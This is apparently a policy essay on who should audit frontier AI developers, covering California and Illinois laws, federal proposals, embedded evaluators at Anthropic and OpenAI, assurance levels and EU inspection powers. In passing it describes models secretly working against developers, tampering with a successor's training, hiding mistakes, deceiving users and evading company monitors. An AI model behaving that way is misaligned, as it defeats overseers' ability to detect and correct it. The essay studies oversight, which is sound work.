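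To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications or accreditations, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards, such as ISO's. Registration makes auditors easier to identify and compare. It is much easier to obtain than designation as an IVO, because the auditor does not have to show that it can find problems such as a forgotten network connection.

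The conduct rules are stricter. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. If the Larkfield engineer who maintained the firewall joined an audit firm in March, she could not audit that firewall until the following March. The 12-month rule is useful, but it doesn't address moves from the auditor to the client. An auditor who hopes to join Larkfield next year has at least as much reason to be lenient, and only the general ban on conflicting interests would apply to him.

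Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years and tell the agency within 90 days about material changes to their published details. Each report must contain:

- the scope and objectives of the audit, and its limitations
- the results, with supporting documentation
- measures to correct any deficiencies
- a description of whether the client followed its own internal safety standards
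- a signed and dated statement of compliance

The requirement to describe limitations could be the most valuable. An auditor who saw only exported logs would have to say so in the report, where a client's lawyers, a court or a later investigator could find it. The ten-year rule also helps, because it may take years for anyone to learn that an approved control never worked.

The agency can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Removal will be a serious penalty after 2028, because unregistered firms will no longer be able to sell this kind of audit. Accountants and accounting firms in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules, and the state's accountancy board coordinates enforcement against them.

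Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom sped up both by executive order. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets a date of 1 December 2027 for the section of the Government Code that covers the register. Mondaq's briefing also gives 1 May 2027 for the register, but the order attaches that date only to the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs, which SB 813 had required by January 2028. Neither SB 813 nor the order sets a deadline for the agency to designate its first IVO.

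### The November 2026 recommendations

The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to study stronger measures with outside experts. One was to require large frontier developers to embed designated IVOs in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations. Another was independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must file. It was also to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models and a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report.

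Newsom presented the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November. Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on it, and the system it proposes is much closer to a regulatory market than SB 813 is. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to have their models independently tested and verified throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the news agency Anadolu, reports that licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

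These proposals would fill many of the gaps in SB 813. The state would have a standard for judging results and would see those results without having to ask the developer. It could also revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes the aim as ensuring that auditors produce accurate risk assessments and not "regulatory theater".

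The experts were more tentative about who should choose the auditor. They recommended that California "consider" having state officials assign evaluations, so that developers would no longer hire their own auditors. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR explained that this might help because auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. His remark is hard to dismiss because he was describing his own organisation's position. Other industries offer direct evidence on whether changing who selects and pays auditors changes what they report.

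The state's summary does not include mandatory embedding among the main proposals, although it was first on the order's list of topics to study. The summary gives the stages at which developers must undergo verification but not where the verifiers would work. Anadolu's account refers to "sufficient access" to the models, which a developer could provide remotely. Neither account makes the report's position on embedding clear.

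None of this is binding. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The record of earlier audit bills suggests the mandatory parts will meet the most resistance.

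### Illinois and Congress

Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026 and Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign. According to the California committee's analysis, the bill requires any developer of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the reports, and the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

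Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to be audited but does not set up any body to vet the auditors. The auditors must disclose their conflicts of interest and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist for frontier AI. California has created a way to recognise good auditors but does not require developers to use them. A developer could combine the two systems by hiring a California IVO for its Illinois audit.

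Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, a federal centre for AI standards would license IVOs, and every large frontier developer would have to retain one twice a year. The IVO would check compliance with the Act and judge whether the developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. Developers would have to give it timely access to unredacted materials, personnel and records. The centre would receive the findings and could refer a case to the attorney general.

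| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | November 2026 report | Great American AI Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Law | Recommendations | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Legislature passed it in May 2026 |
| Who vets the auditor | Government Operations Agency, by designation | Government Operations Agency, by registration | The state, by licence | Federal AI standards centre, by licence | Nobody |
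| Criteria | Skill in assessing risk, technical staff, independence | Disclosure of services and procedures, independence rules | Independence and technical expertise | Qualifications, conflict rules and practice standards, which the centre would write | General auditing standards, disclosure of conflicts |
| Mandatory audits | No | No | Yes, at all stages | Yes, twice a year | Yes, every year |
| Access | Depends on the contract | Apparently depends on the contract | "Sufficient access" to models | Unredacted materials, personnel and records | All materials reasonably necessary |
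| Who pays | The developer may, at market rates | Normally the client | The developer, though the state might choose the auditor | The developer hires the IVO | The developer hires the auditor |
| How an auditor loses its status | Suspension or termination of the designation | Removal from the register | Revocation | Suspension or revocation | It has no licence to lose |

Even the federal draft's access terms do not give auditors a clear right to enter a developer's premises unannounced. A phrase like "reasonably necessary" is also open to dispute. An auditor checking Larkfield's network would say it needs to query the live firewall, and Larkfield might reply that an exported copy of the rules is enough.

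The federal draft also relies on a troubled body to issue the licences. That body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently had the centre's officials report informally to one of its own offices. Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but a licensing body under political direction could favour particular verifiers or developers.

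### Whether there are enough verifiers

Opponents of AB 1405 argued that there are almost no auditors to license. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked common procedures, professional rules and the resources for complex audits. These groups have an interest in that conclusion, because many of their members would face the audits. But METR and Apollo Research would probably agree that auditors lack the resources.

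The federal centre receives only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and private investigations are expensive by comparison. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which developers charge for running their models, and that OpenAI paid for the credits. Even without salaries, that equals 4% of the federal centre's annual budget. Few nonprofits could have paid that much without help from the company they were investigating.

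The number of specialists needed may be less of an obstacle. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI amounts to about two person-years of work if its team is full time. ITPro reports that OpenAI's first phase consists of five assignments, including two by METR. If each were as large as Apollo's, a generous assumption because Transluce's is much shorter, one round at one developer would take about ten person-years. A yearly round at all six companies that signed the White House Accord would then occupy about 60 full-time specialists, and the twice-yearly schedule in the federal draft about 120. These rough figures leave out smaller developers and the many companies that only use AI. On these numbers, a mandate for frontier developers looks feasible, although developers would be trying to hire the same specialists.

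The simplest reply from supporters of licensing is that auditors will appear when there is reliable demand. A research group can't easily borrow money or hire 20 people on the chance that a developer will invite it in next year, but it could do both if the law guaranteed customers. On this view, voluntary schemes like SB 813 help cause the shortage of auditors that critics cite against mandatory ones. The argument is plausible for the number of auditors but less so for their quality, because a sudden legal requirement also attracts firms that are good mainly at producing reports.

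States can also use existing auditors. SB 813 directs the agency to accept earlier audits that satisfy its requirements, where practicable, which should help companies that have paid for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, according to Mondaq. Accounting firms and accredited certifiers could also enter the market by hiring machine-learning specialists. But the agency might accept a management-system audit in place of technical work.

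Others would put public or pooled money into the field. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework includes grants for new organisations, as well as government or pooled funding so that evaluators need not depend on any one developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. California's November report recommends a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors to fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud-computing service. If auditors could use it, the state might cover some of the computing costs that OpenAI covered for METR.

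Supporters can add that a government inspectorate would face the same shortage and would usually pay less. The federal centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months.

The shortage does weaken licensing, and these replies don't fully answer that problem. The threat of revocation deters a verifier only if the government can manage without that verifier. If California licensed three IVOs and made audits compulsory, withdrawing one licence would send a third of the market to two already busy firms. Officials would be tempted to issue a warning instead, and the verifier would know that. A state could reduce the problem by starting with the few largest developers, as Illinois does with its revenue threshold, and by letting a suspended verifier finish its current audits under supervision. It could also delay the mandate until perhaps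 six or eight firms were qualified, but firms may not enter the market without a mandate.

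## The case for deep access and evaluators inside the company

A licensed or accredited auditor still sees only what the developer lets it see. People who put access first think access matters more than credentials, because even an excellent auditor working from exported documents will find only the problems that appear in them. They want auditors to read internal records at the source, talk privately to the staff who do the work and, where possible, stay for months.

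*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out this case in detail. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, an organisation that launched in January 2026 with the paper as its founding framework, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Several of his 47 co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would all gain work if developers adopted the proposals. Others are academics with no obvious stake. The paper cautions that not every author endorses every claim.

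### What such an audit covers

Brundage and colleagues describe frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

The standards include the developer's own safety policies, so an audit can include a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether the company follows its published safety framework. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, promises in its framework to test a new model's hacking ability before any employee uses the model. The reviewer would compare the date of the test with the date of the first login. This check takes little work and its result is hard to dispute, but it does not show whether the test was any good, and a developer can make the review easier to pass by promising less. The paper therefore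 recommends that auditors also apply regulations and the industry's best practices.

The auditors would examine the whole company because risk depends on the hardware, the surrounding software and how managers make decisions, as well as on the model. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw conclusions about the whole. For example, a model might refuse every request for help with a cyberattack, but a thief who copied it from a poorly guarded server could train the refusals away. The paper would have auditors cover four kinds of risk: theft, deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

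Apollo Research adds that outside testing begins too late. Testers have usually received a model shortly before its public release. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* described independent evaluations of early versions of its models before deployment, on subjects such as deception and offensive hacking. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before that point, perhaps by tampering with the training of its successor. Apollo says that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on procedures, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where a model runs, and testers cannot check these procedures by questioning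 the model.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and they take less for granted as the levels rise.

The definitions in this table come from Brundage and colleagues. The evidence listed shows one plausible way to apply them to the claim that nobody used an unreleased model outside its approved scope.

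| Level | Definition | Evidence for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice; auditors mainly judge a particular system and rely on the company's information | The written approval for one model, exported usage logs, an interview with the responsible manager, a test of whether an unapproved account can log in |
| AAL-2 | Greater access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a fuller view of company-level risks | Direct queries of the live logs for all unreleased models, records of exceptions and incidents, computing records to compare with the logs, interviews with staff whom the auditor chooses |
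| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes; not yet feasible | The auditor's own monitoring wherever people or programs can reach a model, so that the audit does not depend on the company's logs |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company; not yet feasible | An account of every copy of each model and of all the hardware that could run it, from measurements the company can't falsify |

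Suppose Larkfield approves an unreleased model for internal programming only, and a sales engineer lets a prospective customer try it for an afternoon through her account. An AAL-1 audit would probably miss this, because the exported logs would show an authorised employee on an authorised laptop. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the logs with the computing records, but the session would appear in both. That comparison is better at exposing a large training run that somebody kept out of the logs. Even if the afternoon session were unlogged, eight processors would use only about 32 processor-hours, too few to notice in the records of a company that uses a million a month.

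The auditor would most likely learn of the demonstration from one of the engineer's colleagues or from the message in which she arranged it. So for small exceptions like this one, access to people and their messages may matter more than access to machines. The AAL-4 requirement addresses a different worry, that Larkfield's managers know about forbidden use and have arranged the records to hide it.

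The paper proposes that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and that the leading few reach AAL-2 soon. The top two levels need further research. These near-term goals are modest compared with the paper's long-term vision, and a reader of an AAL-2 report would still have to assume that the company had not tried to deceive the auditors.

Findings would also hold only under stated conditions. If Larkfield began using another unreleased model a week after the audit, the conclusion would not cover that model. Brundage and colleagues want such findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. They would combine periodic deep audits with automated monitoring and with extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

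### Who would check these auditors

Credentials still matter when access comes first. An evaluator who can read a developer's source code can also leak it, and an incompetent one can read the right log and miss the evidence in it. The paper proposes a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program with several tiers of certification and endorsements for specialities. The evaluation organisations would set it up themselves, which could be quicker than waiting for an international standard but would let the first auditors write the entry requirements for their competitors.

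Policymakers would add an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would pay for public analyses of audit quality. The paper also calls for standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop for a lenient auditor. It would require cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction, which goes further than California's AB 1405.

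This view overlaps a good deal with the case for accreditation and licensing. The two differ mostly on what to do first. Someone who starts with credentials can settle the terms of access later, whereas Brundage and colleagues would make access part of the definition of an audit and lower the level of assurance when a developer refuses it.

### From written answers to a desk inside the company

For years METR had to take whatever access developers offered. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement METR made after GPT-4's release describing informal pilots with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The companies had provided some non-public access and free compute, but METR had no formal arrangements or commitments on access yet.

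By 2026 METR was reviewing Anthropic's own risk assessments. For its first review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received a version that restored five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR lists this material in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and tries to indicate where non-public evidence informed a conclusion. This kind of desk review is much better than one based on public documents. Reviewers would still have trouble with the Larkfield demonstration, because whoever answered their questions might never have heard of it.

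METR published proposed terms for deeper work on 14 October 2026. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. For its own experiments on unreleased models, METR wants access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones. That includes the company's training code and simulation tools.

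Private interviews let employees speak without a manager in the room. Timely publication matters because developers replace their models within months. If a developer refuses part of the access, disclosing the refusal in the report at least lets readers know not to take a lack of findings in that area as reassurance.

Publication was the hard part of the negotiations. In the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets. One source told the agency that Anthropic had recently become more open in its talks, according to CNA. Another said that the information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk, which is why the dispute keeps coming back.

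### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, as quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

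METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories the two defined in advance. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, these are the same three kinds of information that are off limits to the team, which is plausible because the team may come across some of it anyway. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

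METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the second tier receive less information but can also publish without permission. SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader rights after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture.

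According to Anthropic's announcement, a proper evaluation of a frontier model requires expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. SecureBio's current terms don't give it that freedom to publish. First-tier reviews may well be useful to Anthropic, but readers should give a favourable one less weight because they can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

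Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* recounts that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. He promised independent evaluators employee-level access, and the company has largely kept that promise with METR. The main exception is model architecture, which could matter for assessing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its decisions, though not for checking who used a model. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

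Another worry is that the team is too small. Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the paperwork. If the six stayed for a year, they would work about 1,300 days, more than 40 times the 31 auditor-days estimated for an initial ISO/IEC 42001 audit of a company with 3,000 staff. That is enough to investigate a handful of claims in depth, but Krell is probably right that it is too little to cover the whole company. METR's findings will provide little evidence about the areas the team does not reach.

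### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman matched Amodei's pledge on the same day in September, promising evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, and each assessor has a different assignment.

Apollo Research will test four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

- training did not give models an incentive to do so
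- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

To do this, Apollo will receive relevant code and training data, records of training runs, and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training). The access covers only the claims, models and periods the two sides have agreed on. Within those limits, OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the data look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

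METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. In a footnote that Mother Jones found, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. A second METR assessment would test whether OpenAI's monitoring systems detect such behaviour, but the parties had not settled its scope at the time of the announcement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

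Transluce's team will be on site at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. It can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which models reason before they answer. It can also read selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier tests, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI must approve each team member and any request for more access. Transluce says it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

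Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models as they compute, will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may improve OpenAI's models a great deal, but it hardly fits the usual definition of an audit.

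| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools roughly on a par with the company's own risk assessors | Code, data, training records and checkpoints for agreed questions | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts, safety cases |
| Conversations with staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
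| Redactions | Narrow categories, defined in advance | Confidential information, including supporting evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No company veto | OpenAI must attest to what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about internal-only models |
| Right to explain the limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

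OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the company's own assessors, writes that its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad counters that the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. She may be right about the models, since outsiders rarely see raw chains of thought or unfinished checkpoints. The assessors' access differs from employees' access mostly in who can talk to whom and who decides what is relevant.

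Restrictions on interviews can matter even if OpenAI chooses the employees in good faith. Suppose three people in a research department of 500 know about an unapproved use of a model, and the company authorises 20 people for interviews without knowing who those three are. The chance that none of the 20 knows about it is about 88%. Apollo can hear from the other 480, but it has to involve OpenAI before it can pursue the conversation, and an employee who is worried about her job may well decide not to continue.

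### Whether OpenAI can block a finding

News reports differ on how much control OpenAI has over the assessment. Mother Jones wrote that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, while others stressed its promise not to hide unfavourable data. Under the terms the assessors have published, OpenAI can't suppress a conclusion simply because it is unfavourable, but it can keep some findings, and much of the evidence for others, from the public.

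Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (Apollo, quoted by Mowshowitz). Apollo may then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The terms treat employees' statements more strictly. Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that one training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the terms call an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently from the data. If the relevant records fall outside the agreed period and OpenAI declines to confirm the statement, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how that limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers might not learn what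 the engineer said.

Transluce has editorial control over its report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks arise during internal use. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its users, the finding would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report. The committee, which can also take disputes over access or redactions, can act on the finding. But the public would have to trust it to do so, and outsiders were brought in to reduce the need for that kind of trust.

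Anthropic's agreement with METR contains no comparable ban in its announced terms, so it is the stronger of the two on publication as well as on access. But how tightly the word "narrow" in its redaction clause limits redactions will depend on how the first few disputes are resolved.

### Why developers hold things back

Developers have good reasons for caution. A description of how a company trains its models could save a competitor months of work. According to Clubic, Anthropic is particularly worried about sharing details of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers. Some information, such as the details of a safeguard that doesn't work yet, would also help criminals or hostile governments.

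An evaluator's own security can fail too. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and that somebody had later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes that no sensitive information was exposed, and neither incident shows that it would lose a client's secrets. But a group that holds confidential material from several frontier developers would be an attractive target.

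The agreements already include some safeguards for sensitive information. METR's six employees at Anthropic use Anthropic's laptops, so the most sensitive files don't have to reach METR's own computers. They have also signed binding agreements, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. Brundage and colleagues suggest other methods, such as letting a few members of an audit team read a document on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. A summary helps only if the auditors have some way to check it against the original.

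A short delay before publication is also easy to defend when a report describes an exploitable weakness. AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, requires evaluators to have a policy for this. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of serious flaws when that is likely to reduce harm, and treats security holes more cautiously than most problems with a model's behaviour. So an evaluator can warn the company first without letting it stop publication.

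Secrecy is a fairly convincing reason to restrict access to code and architecture, but a much less convincing reason for OpenAI to choose whom assessors interview, since OpenAI must already approve Transluce's staff after checking them for security and conflicts of interest. Anthropic faces the same competitors and lets its employees talk to METR with far fewer restrictions.

### Access that a company can take back

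The most serious objection is that access by contract lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed to the terms voluntarily. Either could let an agreement expire after an embarrassing report, or renew it for fewer models. An evaluator that expects this may soften a finding to keep its access, even if the company never makes a threat.

One answer is that withdrawing access would embarrass the company. METR can criticise Anthropic's redactions in public, and Apollo can describe the questions it could not assess. If Anthropic sent METR's team home the week after a critical report, customers, journalists and legislators would conclude that the report was the reason. This probably protects evaluators against sudden expulsion. It protects them less well against gradual cuts to their access, because each new limit will come with a plausible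 reason and few people read the conditions of an audit. OpenAI has already offered less than Altman promised, and the programme went ahead despite the criticism that followed in November.

Evaluators can also refuse bad terms if they can afford to. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. An organisation that does not depend on a developer's fees can leave and explain why. The developer would then lose a respected evaluator and, if it had promised an independent auditor under the White House Accord, would have to find a replacement. However, the Accord does not specify who qualifies, so the company could hire someone less demanding.

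The better answer is to put access into law. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and its audit requirement for large developers takes effect on 1 January 2028. In Europe, according to AVERI as reported by MINT Research, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. Supporters of embedding can reasonably say that voluntary pilots prepare for these duties. After a year at Anthropic, METR should be able to tell a legislature which records an auditor needs and which restrictions made METR's own work impossible.

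These laws would make it harder for a developer to end audits altogether, but they do not guarantee auditors a desk, a company laptop or the freedom to talk to anyone who approaches them. An Illinois developer could replace a persistent auditor with a more accommodating one and still comply. If the developer refused to hand over a log, the auditor could cite the statute but would presumably have to wait for the state or a court to enforce it, while the developer kept control of the building and the records.

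## The case for government inspectors

If a developer refuses entry to a private auditor, the auditor can complain, publish or sue, while an inspector with legal powers can return with a court order and the police. Supporters of government inspection think this difference matters more than how carefully anyone vets the auditor, because a private auditor depends on the developer for access and usually for income. Some would also let officials decide whether a developer may release a model.

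### Why a market might reward lenient verifiers

The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, attacks the market in licensed verifiers that Fathom and Gillian Hadfield favour. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Verifiers live on fees from the developers they assess.
2. Developers choose their verifier, so a slow, expensive or strict one loses work to its competitors.
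3. Customers won't reliably correct this. The buyer of a building wants strict fire rules, but some buyers of AI may prefer a verifier that asks for little, because much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people.
4. Penalties for bad verification come late and are small compared with the fees.
5. Verifiers will therefore do the minimum that the government requires and compete on speed and cost.

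Scholl takes his evidence from finance. One example is the credit rating agencies that banks paid before the 2008 crash. He also notes that the accountants of FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. Suppose a verifier earns $10 million a year from a developer and thinks a strict report has a 50% chance of losing it the contract. A strict report then costs it $5 million on average. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of leading to a penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make the strict report more profitable. Losing its licence could cost a large verifier that much, but officials may hesitate to withdraw a licence when few other firms could take over the work.

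Scholl considers having officials assign verifiers at random but objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. He seems to overstate this, since a government could assign more work to verifiers that find more planted faults. His argument also shows only that the market has a flaw. Government inspectors don't depend on developers' fees, so the first two premises don't apply to them, but they may have other reasons to be lenient.

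### Gottheimer's review before release

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants government testers to examine the most powerful AI models before their public release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes his American AI Security Act, which he introduced on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, access to each covered model before release and again after any substantial modification. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

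The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check a model for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 only invites developers to share models and rules out mandatory licensing. Rep. Josh Gottheimer objected the same day that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He accepts that private testers can help developers but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His point about clearances is convincing for weapons, because a tester who has never seen classified research may not recognise which of a model's answers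 are dangerous. His point about capacity is weaker, since the NSA would recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

The bill would let the developer deploy a model if the NSA missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would allow the release of any model it had no time to test. Like any pre-release test, the review would also come too late for an incident such as the Hugging Face breach, and it would not show how the developer handles its other unreleased models.

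### What the law adds to a contract

Suppose an inspector suspects that Larkfield, the invented developer with the forgotten internet route, runs unreleased models on a network that is not isolated. If she has a right of entry, she can arrive at a time Larkfield did not choose and watch an engineer open the firewall settings. If she can compel records, she can copy the logs and order the company to keep the rest. She can also question the engineer, record his answer and compare it with his manager's. A private auditor can ask for all of this, but Larkfield would lose only the contract and some goodwill by refusing, whereas it faces a fine if it refuses the inspector.

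The European Union's AI Act includes most of these powers but splits them between general-purpose models and AI systems, which are the products that companies build on models.

The European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Article 92* lets the office evaluate a model if the developer's answers to its questions are insufficient, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Sam Altman promised evaluators similar access in September, but OpenAI then gave them less. The Commission can order a developer to provide this access. It can also make the developer turn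 off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't study their tests and prepare for the next ones.

These rules do not include a right to enter a building. A newer provision, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces, lets officials enter business premises, examine and copy records, ask staff for explanations and seal rooms or files during the inspection. The provision draws on an existing EU law on product checks that allows unannounced visits. If the company obstructs the inspectors, national authorities must help them, with the police where appropriate. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but may not ask whether the inspection is necessary.

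The right of entry covers only certain AI systems. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office supervises systems made by the same company or group as their underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. A developer's own chatbot would normally qualify.

| | METR's contract with Anthropic | EU powers over models | EU powers over AI systems |
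|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Office space at the company | No right of entry | Entry to business premises in the EU |
| Records | Most internal tools, with agreed exclusions | Documents, code, weights, hosting infrastructure | Any relevant records, with copies |
| Staff | May share information as with a colleague | Questions go to the company | Inspectors may question staff and record the answers |
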